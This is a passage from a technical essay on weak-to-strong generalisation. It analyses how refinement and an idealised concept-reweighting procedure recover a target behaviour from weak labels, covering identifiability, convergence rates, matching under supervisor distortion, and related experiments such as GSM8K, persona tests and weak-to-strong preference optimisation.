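Distortion can also help. A supervisor who put an analogy in every answer would use more analogies than the strong model expects under A, but five of her answers would still give A a share of 0.97. The damage depends on whether the distortion moves her answers towards another concept, so exaggerated pirate talk is probably harmless.

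Somerstep and colleagues also analyse numerical answers corrected one at a time. They find that the weight left on a wrong concept $k$ is at most about $p(k \mid x)\,e^{-c\Delta_k^2}$. Here $p(k \mid x)$ is the concept's source weight for the question, $c$ is a positive constant, and $\Delta_k$ is the distance between the weak answer that the strong model expects under $k$ and the supervisor's typical answer under the right concept. A large distance makes the error very small, even with a single label.

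The building example shows how distortion undermines this. Suppose the strong model expects an estimate of about 20 days from a careful method and about 10 days from a hasty one. If a careful supervisor writes 20, the hasty method looks unlikely. If a bias lowers her estimate to 13, it is closer to the 10 days expected from the hasty method, so the strong model shifts towards that method. The formula's derivation avoids this problem by assuming that the strong model has the right expectations about the supervisor's answers.

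The linear model in the transfer-learning paper assumes that such cases do not occur. The paper's separate analysis of text excludes the extreme case where the supervisor's version of the right concept is identical to the strong model's version of a wrong one.

More capable strong models may be more vulnerable to distortion. A model that knows a lot about people could have a concept such as "someone who tries to use analogies and often fails". That concept would fit the supervisor's answers better than either A or B, so a long prompt would lead the model to select it. It would then reproduce her failures along with her intentions. With infer-and-respond, she would at least have a chance to notice this.

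### The GSM8K comparison

Somerstep and colleagues illustrate the gap with a comparison on GSM8K, where the weak supervisors were small models fine-tuned on correct solutions. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst when trained on the weak labels, better on refined labels, and best on labels from GPT-4o, which stood in for an oracle.

The theory predicts this ranking, but several other explanations would also fit. GPT-4o is a stronger model, so its labels can contain solutions that GPT-3.5-Turbo would not find under any of its concepts. The idealised procedure only reweights existing concepts, so its target is GPT-3.5-Turbo at its best, including any arithmetic mistakes it makes while using the right method. A student of GPT-4o could do better than that target, or worse if GPT-4o's solutions contain mistakes or are hard for GPT-3.5-Turbo to learn from.

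GPT-4o was also both a source of labels and the grader. The answer key limits how much this could affect the scores, but the grader judged the reasoning as well as the final number, so it may have favoured solutions written in its own style.

Yang and colleagues' experiments on the same problems suggest that refined labels can also contain flawed reasoning. Around 90% of the refined labels that matched the supervisor's final answer had the correct final answer, but when GPT-4o checked a sample of these solutions step by step, it found only 74% to 78% free of errors. Even students trained only on refined labels with correct final answers scored five to eight percentage points below the ceiling. Flawed reasoning and the smaller number of labels left after filtering may each explain part of this gap, and neither has to involve the wrong concept.

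Another of their results fits the idea that the strong model has abilities it uses too rarely. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, the student trained on two rounds of refined labels solved 64% of the test problems when it gave its most likely answer. With ten attempts at each problem, it found the correct answer at least once for 81% of them. However, a model that uses one good method and makes random slips would also improve with more attempts.

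Repeating the GPT-3.5-Turbo comparison with more examples in the prompt would help to separate these explanations. The gap should narrow quickly if the refined labels fall short because a few examples leave too much weight on the wrong concept, but most of it should remain if they fall short because GPT-4o is better at mathematics.

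## How does the idealised procedure recover the target?

Refinement goes wrong because the strong model has to guess which concept lies behind a handful of weak answers. The idealised procedure in the refinement paper uses the whole set of weak labels to estimate how often the supervisor uses each concept, and takes the answers themselves from the strong model. It therefore doesn't have to identify which concept produced a particular answer.

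### The four steps

The procedure needs two sets of data. The source data are questions with the untuned strong model's answers and, where they exist, answers from a version of the weak model that nobody has trained for the task. The target data are questions with weak labels. Somerstep and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. *Fit the source.* They look for the mixture of concepts that makes the source data most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. For each concept, the fit describes the strong model's answers, the weak model's answers, the questions that tend to call the concept up, and its weight.
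2. *Fit the target.* They do the same with the weak labels, which gives the supervisor's actual way of answering under each concept and the concept's weight in the target.
3. *Match the concepts.* Each fit numbers its concepts in an arbitrary order, so concept 1 in the source may be concept 2 in the target. For each source concept, they find the target concept with the most similar weak answers.
4. *Recombine.* They give each source concept the weight of its match in the target, and keep the strong model's answers.

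In symbols, the estimated target is

$$\hat q(y \mid x) = \sum_k \hat t_{a(k)}(x)\; \hat p(y \mid x, k)$$

where $a(k)$ is the target concept matched to source concept $k$, $\hat t$ is its estimated weight for question $x$, and $\hat p(y \mid x,k)$ is how the strong model answers under concept $k$.

The weak labels determine only the proportions and the matches, so the supervisor's own answers do not enter the result as they do in weak training. If the proportions and matches are right, no bias remains. In the pirate task, step 2 would find a single way of answering, in dialect and with poor factual knowledge. Step 3 would match it to the strong model's pirate persona, and step 4 would give that persona all the weight, so the answer would be Paul Newman.

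Researchers often have no weak answers for the source. The procedure uses these answers only for matching, so Somerstep and colleagues suggest comparing the supervisor's concepts with the strong model's own answers instead. The match then has to hold despite the full difference between the weak and strong versions of the same concept.

### Working out the weights when the rates are known

In the analogy example, the supervisor's answers contain an analogy 80% of the time under concept A (analogies) and 30% of the time under concept B (plain explanations). If 55% of her answers contain one, A's share $t$ of the target follows from

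$$0.8\,t + 0.3\,(1-t) = 0.55, \qquad t = \frac{0.55-0.3}{0.8-0.3} = 0.5$$

Given the same labels, refinement reached a share of 0.25 with one answer in the prompt and zero with unlimited answers. The equation gives the correct share, and more labels make the estimate more precise. It is typically off by about 0.1 with 100 labels and about 0.01 with 10,000.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the same idea to correct classifiers, such as a program that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the program's training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but one January it classifies 5% of patients as having it. They estimate the true rate by inverting the program's confusion matrix from the training period and applying the inverse to the predicted rates. The program can be biased or inaccurate as long as the matrix has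 an inverse. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate is consistent, and that it needs more data as the classes become harder to tell apart. If the supervisor used analogies 60% of the time under A and 50% under B, she would need about 25 times as many labels for the same precision.

The same correction would work on refined labels. With one answer in the prompt, A's share of the refined labels was $(1+t)/6$, so anyone who knew this formula could turn a refined share of 0.25 back into a target share of 0.5. The refined labels still contain the information about the target, so refinement's error in this example comes from leaving the confusion uncorrected.

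The difficulty is knowing the rates. Lipton and colleagues assume that pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both periods. The equivalent assumption for a weak supervisor would be that she introduces no distortion. Suppose the target is all A, but the supervisor gives an analogy in only 70% of her answers, rather than the assumed 80%. The equation then gives (0.7 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.8, so a fifth of the student's answers would be plain explanations, however many labels she supplied. The idealised procedure avoids this error by estimating her actual rates in step 2.

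### What it takes to estimate the rates as well

A single yes-or-no mark is not enough to recover both the rates and the weights. For example, an overall analogy rate of 55% fits a target that is 50% A, with rates of 80% and 30%. It also fits a target that is 90% A, with rates of 60% and 10%, or one that is 25% A, with rates of 100% and 40%. A quantity is *identifiable* if only one value fits unlimited data of the available kind, so neither the weights nor the rates are identifiable here.

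More marks can solve this. Suppose a researcher also records whether each answer addresses the reader as "you" and whether it avoids equations. Suppose too that the three marks occur independently under a given concept. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) shows that three yes-or-no marks are then enough to identify two concepts, apart from exceptional cases such as a mark that is equally common under both. Two marks are not enough, because they give three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

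The reason three marks work is that they occur together more often than chance would allow, since an answer with one of them probably comes from the concept that favours all three. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two concepts in how often mark $i$ occurs. The covariance of two marks, and the average product of all three marks' deviations from their means, are

$$c_{ij} = t(1-t)\,d_i d_j, \qquad m = t(1-t)(1-2t)\,d_1 d_2 d_3$$

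Combining them cancels the unknown rates:

$$\frac{m^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}} = \frac{(1-2t)^2}{t(1-t)}$$

If a target is 80% A and the supervisor produces each mark 70% of the time under A and 30% under B, each mark appears in 62% of her answers. The strong model's assumed rates of 80% under A and 30% under B would then give A a share of only 0.64. The covariances are 0.0256 and $m$ is about −0.0061, so the ratio is 2.25 and $t$ is either 0.8 or 0.2. Both values describe the same solution, in which one concept accounts for 80% of the answers and has mark rates of 70%, while the other accounts for 20% and has mark rates of 30%. The data don't identify which concept is A, so the procedure needs step 3. That step uses the assumed rates to match the concept at 70% to A, which gives A its correct share of 0.8.

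The number of marks needed grows slowly with the number of concepts. Allman and colleagues prove that $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil + 1$ yes-or-no marks are generally enough for $r$ concepts, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 21 marks would do for 1,000 concepts. Having more independent frequencies than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. With three concepts and four marks, there are 15 independent frequencies and 14 unknowns, but infinitely many solutions fit the same data.

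### The conditions

Somerstep and colleagues assume, instead of counting marks, that the distribution of answers under every concept follows a known type of formula with unknown parameters. They also require these distributions to be *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. A 1968 theorem by Yakowitz and Spragins, which *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) extends, shows that a mixture has only one explanation, apart from the naming of its parts, exactly when this condition holds.

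Single yes-or-no marks violate the condition, because a concept with an analogy rate of 55% looks the same as an even mixture of concepts with rates of 80% and 30%. *A Cramér-Wold theorem for mixtures* (2024) shows that bell curves satisfy it, so if each concept's numerical answers follow a bell curve, unlimited data reveal every curve and its weight.

The refinement paper also requires the functions that describe which questions call up each concept to be linearly independent. Its proof treats these functions as the distribution of questions under each concept, and the paper assumes that the source and the target have the same overall distribution of questions. Together, these assumptions force the concept weights to be the same in the source and the target, which leaves nothing to learn. The problem looks repairable. *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen,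 Ho and Rinaldo, 2024) uses such functions only to choose a concept once the question is given, and holds one concept's function fixed so that the solution is unique.

Xie and colleagues treat text as the output of a hidden Markov model. The text moves through unobserved states, such as "name", "nationality" and "occupation" in a biography, and each state produces a word. A concept is a set of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. Somerstep and colleagues prove that such concepts are identifiable if texts can be arbitrarily long and every state has an *anchor word*, a word that no other state can produce. "Peruvian" might be an anchor word for nationality, but "Baker" is not an anchor word because it could be a name or an occupation.

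Anchor words reveal the path through the states. If two concepts have different transition probabilities, the proof uses a loop of states that is more likely under one concept than the other. Repeating the loop enough times in a text makes the ratio of the text's probabilities under the two concepts as large as desired, so no choice of weights can make the concepts cancel out. Somerstep and colleagues call the anchor-word assumption "fairly strong". Allman and colleagues show that a single hidden Markov model is generally identifiable without anchor words, but their result does not directly apply to a mixture of several.

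The matching condition requires the supervisor's version of each concept to be closer to the strong model's expectation for that concept than to its expectation for any other. Formally, the squared distance to the expectation for the right concept must be below some limit $c$, and the squared distance to the expectation for every other concept must be above $c + \Delta$, for some margin $\Delta > 0$.

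This condition rules out one of the cases in which refinement failed, where the supervisor means A every time but uses an analogy in only 50% of her answers. That rate is closer to the 30% expected under B than to the 80% expected under A. If the other two marks are distorted in the same way, step 3 matches her concept to B, and the student never uses an analogy. The table gives A's share with unlimited labels. The last column assumes three marks with identical rates, and refinement uses only the analogy mark.

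| Case | Correct share | Refinement, one answer in the prompt | Equation with assumed rates | Idealised procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A, no distortion | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Half A, no distortion | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All A, marks in 70% of answers | 1 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1 |
| All A, marks in 50% of answers | 1 | 0.23 | 0.4 | 0 |

The idealised procedure is the best of the three methods under mild distortion and the worst under severe distortion, because a wrong match moves all of a concept's weight at once. An undistorted mark could prevent the mismatch, and so could the questions, since the theory assumes that the same kinds of question call up a concept in both the source and the target. If the strong model uses analogies mainly for abstract topics, a target concept that appears mainly on abstract topics is probably A. Step 3 as printed does not use this information, because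 it compares only the weak answers.

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that needs no matching. Suppose two hospitals have the same hidden groups of patients in different proportions. The method assumes that each group looks the same in both hospitals, so it can estimate the second hospital's proportions directly for the groups found in the first, whatever order those groups are in. However, it needs extra information about the first hospital's patients, such as doctors' summaries and a proxy for the hidden group (for example, the region where a patient lives). Somerstep and colleagues don't need this information and allow distortion, but they have to assume the form of the distributions and a safe margin for matching.

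Like refinement, all of these methods require the source to contain every concept that the target uses.

### How fast the error shrinks

Somerstep and colleagues prove that their procedure is consistent if the two fits are. They suppose that, with $n$ examples, the squared error of each estimated parameter is very likely to be below $(\log n / n)^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When answers are numbers, the distance between the estimated average answer and the target's is then, apart from logarithms, at most a constant times

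$$\min(n_{\text{source}},\, n_{\text{weak}})^{-\alpha/2}$$

The argument goes like this:

1. With enough data, every estimate is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth.
2. The supervisor's version of a concept is less than $\sqrt{c}$ from its correct match and more than $\sqrt{c+\Delta}$ from any other concept. Errors in the estimates change each distance by at most $2\varepsilon$, so every match is correct once $4\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\sqrt{c+\Delta}-\sqrt{c}$.
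3. With correct matches, the result is a weighted average of estimated answers. Small errors in the answers or weights cause proportionately small errors in the average, so the total error is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$.

The printed proof applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, where it does not hold, so it understates how much data reliable matching requires. The error does not affect the limit, because $\varepsilon$ still goes to zero while the margin stays the same.

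The smaller of the two data sets determines the guarantee. A million weak labels help little if there are only a thousand answers from the strong model, although generating those answers takes only computing time.

Halving the error takes four times as much data if $\alpha$ is 1, 16 times as much if it is 1/2, and 256 times as much if it is 1/4. For mixtures of regression rules with bell-curve noise, Somerstep and colleagues give a value of 1/4, based on a theorem in *Convergence Rates for Gaussian Mixtures of Experts* (Ho, Yang and Jordan, 2019). Under that theorem, the error itself shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so the squared error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. This makes $\alpha$ equal to 1/2, so the procedure is faster here than Somerstep and colleagues state.

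Ho and colleagues derive this rate for fits with more concepts than the data contain. This is normal when the number of concepts is unknown, and it also happens if a researcher fits several personas to labels that are all in pirate dialect. Two fitted concepts can then together represent one real concept in many slightly different ways, which are nearly indistinguishable given the data. Small changes to the model can slow convergence further. If each linear rule includes a constant term and the noise level is unknown, some parameters converge more slowly than $n^{-1/4}$.

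The speed depends on a stricter version of linear independence, which *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026) calls *strong identifiability*. The distributions must be linearly independent of their own derivatives as well as of each other. Roughly, a small change in one parameter must not look like a small change in another.

Nguyen and colleagues study what happens when the concept weights depend on the question and the strong model's average answer is a mixture of rules. For suitable curved rules, such as small neural networks, the error after $n$ examples shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for a concept that the fit represents once, and like $n^{-1/4}$ for one that it represents several times. For linear rules, the error shrinks more slowly than any power of $n$, possibly only like $1/\log n$. At that rate, going from a thousand examples to a million would halve the error.

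Even with linear rules, however, the average answer of the whole mixture converges at nearly the $n^{-1/2}$ rate. A fit can therefore predict the strong model's present behaviour very well while its estimates of the individual concepts are still badly wrong. This would be harmless for most purposes, but the idealised procedure reweights the concepts, so errors that cancelled under the old weights may no longer cancel.

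### The persona test

Somerstep and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on the persona task from their 2024 paper. They used the same four families of weak model, with GPT-4o-mini as the student and training questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions for language models. The researchers assumed that the strong model was a mixture of a desirable and an undesirable persona, and replaced the statistical fits with simpler tools:

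1. They sorted answers from the strong model into clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups similar data points around central points.
2. They compared the clusters with the weak labels by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and chose the closest cluster.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the strong model's answers from that cluster.

On the same two sets of test questions as in 2024, weak training again lowered accuracy and refinement again left the persona incomplete. The clustering method taught the persona without reducing accuracy, as the theory predicts when every training answer comes from the strong model and from the right concept.

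However, the experiment did not test the part of the procedure that estimates the concept weights, because training on one chosen cluster gives that concept a weight of 1 and every other concept a weight of 0. If half of the weak labels had been in the persona and half in an ordinary voice, the same method would still have trained the student on a single cluster. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on mixed targets, where refinement fails even with longer prompts.

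A persona is also unusually easy to identify, because pirate dialect appears many times in every answer. Somerstep and colleagues chose the task because the persona is independent of accuracy, which also means that the supervisor's factual mistakes do not interfere with the matching step. In mathematics, a concept might be a method of solving a problem, and a supervisor who applies a good method incorrectly may write something that looks like a bad method.

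The assumption that the strong model already mixes the two personas is also convenient. Chatbots rarely answer ordinary questions as pirates. If one answer in a thousand came out that way, 10,000 samples would contain only about ten pirate answers to train on. A researcher could get more by asking the model to talk like a pirate, but then she would already know which concept she wanted and would be using the weak labels only to confirm her choice.

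## What blocks the idealised procedure on real language models, and what might get round it?

The persona test avoided most of the difficulty because the researchers knew both personas in advance. Nobody has a list of concepts for mathematical reasoning, however, and fitting a mixture to thousands of solutions may take too much data or computing time. A supervisor's mistakes can also hide which concept she had in mind. Researchers have tested partial remedies for some of these problems, though mostly for other purposes.

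### Finding the concepts

One way to find concepts without naming them in advance is to look for patterns in a model's *activations*, the numbers that its network computes as it reads and writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did this for nine pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a *base model*, fresh from pretraining, and a *thinking model*, which developers had made by training the base model to reason step by step. The method has four steps:

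1. The thinking model writes out its reasoning on many questions, and the researchers average its activations over each sentence.
2. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a short list of patterns. They tried lists of 5 to 50.
3. A language model reads sentences that go with each pattern and describes what they do, such as checking an intermediate result.
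4. They score each list on whether it covers the sentences, whether its descriptions pick out the right ones, and whether its entries differ from one another.

The scores rose with longer lists, but the gains diminished at 10 to 20 patterns, and the researchers chose 5 to 15 for each model. For one model, they repeated the training five times from different random starting points. On average, 93% of the patterns in one run had a close match in another, compared with about 30% in earlier work on much larger autoencoders. Human annotators' descriptions agreed with 14 of the 15 categories found for that model.

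Reasoning may therefore involve a manageable number of kinds of step, although nobody has a true list to check these categories against. The categories describe sentences, however, while the idealised procedure assigns one concept to a whole answer. Treating each sequence of steps as a concept is infeasible, because 15 kinds of step can be arranged in about 3 × 10²³ ways over 20 sentences. The hidden Markov version of the theory fits better, because a way of solving problems would then be a set of probabilities for which kind of step comes next, given the current one. For 15 kinds, that set has 210 free values.

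Venhoff and colleagues also tested something close to the assumption that training changes only how often a model uses each concept. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's activations that produces that kind of step. Then they had the base model write while the thinking model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted a different next word or part of a word, the autoencoder picked a category from the thinking model's activations, and the researchers pushed the base model's activations in the matching direction. They called the result a hybrid.

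The outcome depended on how the thinking model had learned. Four models learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, four by imitating a stronger model's solutions, and one by both methods. The table compares the percentage of problems solved by two thinking models that started from the same base model.

| Thinking model | Test | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Share of gap recovered |
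|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (reinforcement learning) | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B (imitation) | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered on average 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and about 8% for those trained by imitation. (The paper's figure of 11% seems to include the model trained both ways.) On the two harder tests, the larger reinforcement-learning pairs recovered only 49% to 60%. Picking categories at random cut recovery to 20% to 28% in the two pairs where the researchers tried it, so the choice of category mattered.

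These results support the latent concept model when training helps a model make better use of what it can already do, which is also the aim of weak-to-strong training. They are evidence against the latent concept model when training brings in another model's way of reasoning, although Venhoff and colleagues note that their directions may have been poor in those cases.

A weak supervisor could not build the hybrid, because it relies on the finished thinking model throughout. She would have to work out from her own labels how often each kind of step should occur. In principle, she could run her solutions through the strong model and count how often each category activates. Venhoff and colleagues did not test this, and the count might be wrong. For example, if she checks her work badly, that step might activate the category for checking, guessing or something else.

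Training can also find a concept without a list of concepts. In Awano and Suzuki's theory, weak labels steer the strong model to one of a family of candidate features, but their experiments used only synthetic data.

### Fitting the mixture

*Expectation-maximisation* is the usual way to compute the maximum-likelihood fits the procedure needs. It starts from a guess at the concepts, works out how likely each concept is to have produced each answer, re-estimates the concepts using those probabilities as weights, and repeats the last two steps. No round makes the fit worse, but the process can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones and may not be the best overall. K-means, the algorithm from the persona test, is a cruder version that assigns each answer entirely to one cluster.

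*Spectral methods* calculate the concepts directly from averages over the data, so they need no starting guess. The earlier calculation with three marks recovered a concept's weight from covariances in a similar way. Spectral methods work well if the concepts are linearly independent and there is enough data to measure the averages precisely.

Neither approach can separate mixtures that look almost the same. For example, a supervisor might estimate building times by three methods, used equally often, that run over by 0, 4 and 5 days, with random scatter that has a standard deviation of 4 days. A second supervisor's methods might run over by 1, 2 and 6 days with the same scatter. Both supervisors run over by three days on average with the same overall spread, and their error distributions overlap by about 98%. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error would take roughly 3,000 labels, or about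 140,000 if the scatter were 8 days.

*On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (2017) proves that this happens often. It considers mixtures of $k$ round bell curves of equal width, with centres placed at random in a space whose dimension grows like $\log k$. With probability at least $1 - 2/k$, a different mixture has nearly the same density, even though the centres within each mixture are up to about $\sqrt{\log k}$ widths apart. The number of samples needed to distinguish such mixtures grows faster than any fixed power of $k$, whatever the algorithm.

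Computing time can be an obstacle even when there is enough data. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) studies algorithms that use data only through averages, which include the standard forms of expectation-maximisation and spectral methods. It proves that the computation these algorithms need to learn general mixtures of bell curves grows faster than any polynomial. The proof relies on curves that need not be round, and the paper leaves the round case open.

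Both results describe hard cases and don't apply to concepts as far apart as pirate dialect and ordinary prose. Confusing two concepts also does little harm if the strong model gives much the same answers under both. It does harm when the weak supervisor's answers look alike under both concepts but the strong model's differ. For example, a weak supervisor's attempts at a careful method and a hasty one may well look alike when the strong model's do not.

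The fit may work better on activations than on the answers themselves. Venhoff and colleagues got similar results from repeated runs, which suggests that a poor starting guess is not a serious problem for a short list of patterns. But all five runs could have produced the same wrong list. Venhoff and colleagues also fitted a thinking model's own reasoning, which is probably more orderly than a weak supervisor's.

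### What slow convergence would cost

In Somerstep and colleagues' example, the convergence exponent $\alpha$ should be 1/2, not 1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data, not 256 times.

However, 1/4 is the right value for a slightly richer model. Ho and colleagues study linear rules with a constant term and an unknown noise level, fitted with more concepts than the data contain. The constant terms converge at the rate $n^{-1/(2r)}$, where $r$ is the smallest number for which a certain set of polynomial equations has no non-trivial solution. With one surplus concept, $r = 4$ and the rate is $n^{-1/8}$. More surplus concepts can slow it further.

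Someone who starts with 10,000 labels and 10,000 answers from the strong model would have to expand both sets to the sizes in the table.

| $\alpha$ | Case | To halve the error | To cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct number of concepts | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 1/2 | Surplus concepts, no constant terms | 160,000 | 100 million |
| 1/4 | One surplus concept, constant terms, unknown noise | 2.56 million | 1 trillion |

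Ho and colleagues prove that no other estimator can guarantee a faster rate in the two slow cases. Choosing the right number of concepts would avoid the problem, but they point out that searching over the possible numbers takes a lot of computation and that there may be too little data to identify the right one.

Weak labels are much more promising than they appear from the table. Ho and colleagues' theorems also show that the concept weights converge like $n^{-1/2}$, even when the rules converge slowly. The idealised procedure needs only the weights and a rough match from the weak labels, so the slow rates mainly increase the number of answers needed from the strong model, and those are easy to generate.

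This is an inference from the theorems. Somerstep and colleagues' own bound uses a single $\alpha$ for everything. The inference assumes that the weights do not depend on the question and that the researcher merges near-duplicate fitted concepts before recombining them. If it holds, slow convergence is a smaller obstacle than finding or matching the concepts.

### Comparing the weak model before and after training

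Matching fails when the supervisor's version of one concept looks like the strong model's version of a different concept. If the supervisor is a model, researchers can often examine it as it was before its own training. Many of its flaws will appear in both the earlier and later versions, so comparing the two can separate what the model learned in training from what was already there.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, both use this comparison to direct a strong model without matching any concepts. They start from a known result about training that maximises a reward while penalising any move away from the original model. For the best model under that objective, the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after training and its probability before is proportional to the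 answer's reward, apart from a constant for each question. A trained weak model and its original therefore define a reward, which researchers can apply to the strong model:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{strong}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{before}}$ and $\pi_{\text{after}}$ are the weak model's probabilities for answer $y$ to question $x$. A smaller $\gamma$ gives more weight to the change in these probabilities.

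The pirate task shows why this could work. Suppose Falcon-7B names John Wayne 70% of the time and Paul Newman 30%, both before and after it learns the persona. The ratio is then 1 for both names, so it doesn't change the strong model's preference for Newman. Pirate dialect is far more common after training, so its ratio is high, and the strong model adopts the dialect.

If the training also makes Falcon worse at facts, the error no longer cancels. For example, if Falcon names John Wayne 80% of the time after training, and the strong model originally names Newman 95% of the time, then the new model names Newman 92% of the time with $\gamma$ at 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the exponent is 10, and Newman's share falls to 8%.

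Zhu and colleagues train the strong model to reproduce the weak model's change. On each text in a data set, they compare the logarithms of the two ratios and minimise

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{strong}}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the text. The texts only provide places to compare the models, so the method works even on replies that the annotators had rejected.

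In the main experiment, the weak model was Qwen2-1.5B and the strong model was Qwen2-7B, both already trained to follow instructions. The weak model learned from pairs of better and worse replies through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Each score is the percentage of replies that a judge preferred to a reference model's, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

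| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model before DPO | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Weak model after DPO | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Strong model, untuned | 39.7 | 30.7 |
| Strong model, DPO on the same data | 39.3 | 32.1 |
| Strong model, trained on the weak model's change | 49.6 | 47.0 |

A small improvement in the weak model thus led to a large one in the strong model. The strong model also kept its abilities. It solved 78% of GSM8K problems before and after, although the weak model solved only 60%, and its average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by about one point. In a separate run, a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters raised the strong model's Arena-Hard score to 45.0, even though DPO had not improved the weak model itself.

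Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the strong model gained so much more than the weak one, and they did not test pairs with different architectures. The signal was also much less useful when it came from training a base model to follow instructions. Transferring it to a larger base model raised that model's Arena-Hard score only from 7.7 to 9.3. They attribute the small gain to knowledge that the strong model would have needed to learn from fine-tuning, which a change in concept weights cannot supply.

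Zhou and colleagues leave the strong model's parameters unchanged and use the ratio to guide its writing. The strong model drafts several continuations of a few words each, then continues from the drafts with the highest ratio so far. Because the strong model writes every draft, the method works even for models whose probabilities are not public. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the length-corrected score of Llama 3 70B from 34.4 to 37.9, and that of a version of GPT-3.5 from 16.0 to 20.1. The small models that guided them scored only about 10.

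*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the comparison to write training labels, with the weak pair favouring words that became more likely during the weak model's training. The strong model first learns to imitate these labels, then to prefer them to its own replies. The paper reports an average gain of about 16.5% over the untuned models and better results than earlier weak-to-strong methods, including that of Zhu and colleagues. However, the facts in the labels still come from the weak model. If it tended to name John Wayne both before and after training, the contrast does not favour Newman. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the weak model's reward to flow models, which generate data such as images by gradually transforming noise.

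None of these experiments measures whether a method recovers the right concept weights, but the analogy example gives a rough indication. The strong model originally uses analogies 20% of the time. When the target is 100%, the weak model goes from 40% to 80%, and the formula with $\gamma = 1$ brings the strong model to 60%, compared with 33% for refinement with one answer in the prompt. When the target is 50%, the formula with the same $\gamma$ brings the strong model to only 31%. Setting $\gamma$ to about 0.44 brings it to 50% in the second case and 94% in the first. The formula can therefore come close to the target, but no single $\gamma$ is right for every target, and choosing a good one requires some knowledge of the target.

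The untrained weak model's answers could also improve the matching step. In the earlier case of severe distortion, the procedure matched the supervisor to plain explanations because she managed an analogy in only half her answers. If her untrained version were equally bad at analogies, the source data for that concept would also contain analogies in half the answers, and the match would succeed. The persona test compared the weak labels with the strong model's own answers, so it did not try this.

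A human supervisor has no untrained version to compare with. Developers could train a small model on her labels and use the difference between that model before and after training as the signal. This comparison removes the small model's own weaknesses but keeps the mistakes in her labels, so it helps least with the false beliefs that make human supervision a problem.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

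A developer who already uses refinement could keep it and undo its bias with the correction that Lipton and colleagues devised for classifiers. In the analogy example with one weak answer in the prompt, the target share is $t = 6r - 1$, where $r$ is the refined share. Somerstep and colleagues cite the work on classifiers but do not propose using it on refined labels, so what follows is an inference, with no experiment behind it. The steps would be:

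1. Collect practice answers in the supervisor's style for which the concept is known.
2. Refine them and measure the confusion matrix from the results.
3. Refine the real weak labels and count the share $r_k$ of each concept $k$.
4. Solve for the target shares $t_k$ that would produce those counts.
5. Train the student on the refined labels, giving those under concept $k$ a weight of $t_k / r_k$.

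In the example, each refined label with an analogy would count twice and each plain one two thirds of a time.

This correction needs a list of concepts, a way to tell which one a refined label follows, and a matrix that describes the actual supervisor. The matrix must also have an inverse, and a nearly singular matrix is little better than one without an inverse. The formula multiplies any counting error by 6. With 10,000 refined labels, $t$ is typically off by 0.026, while counting analogies directly in the weak labels gives an error of 0.010. If the supervisor used analogies 60% of the time under one concept and 50% under the other, this factor would be 156 and the typical error about 0.6, making the estimate worthless.

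Part of this error is avoidable noise, which the strong model adds by picking one concept at random for each refined label. If researchers can read the model's probability for each concept and average these probabilities instead, the inversion becomes as precise as counting the analogies, and they don't have to decide in advance which marks to count.

Long prompts can make the inversion impossible when the target is a mixture. In the limit of long prompts, every target share up to about 52% produces refined labels with no analogies, so no calculation can distinguish a share of 10% from one of 50%. Keeping the prompts short, or filling each one with answers that share a concept, would help avoid this.

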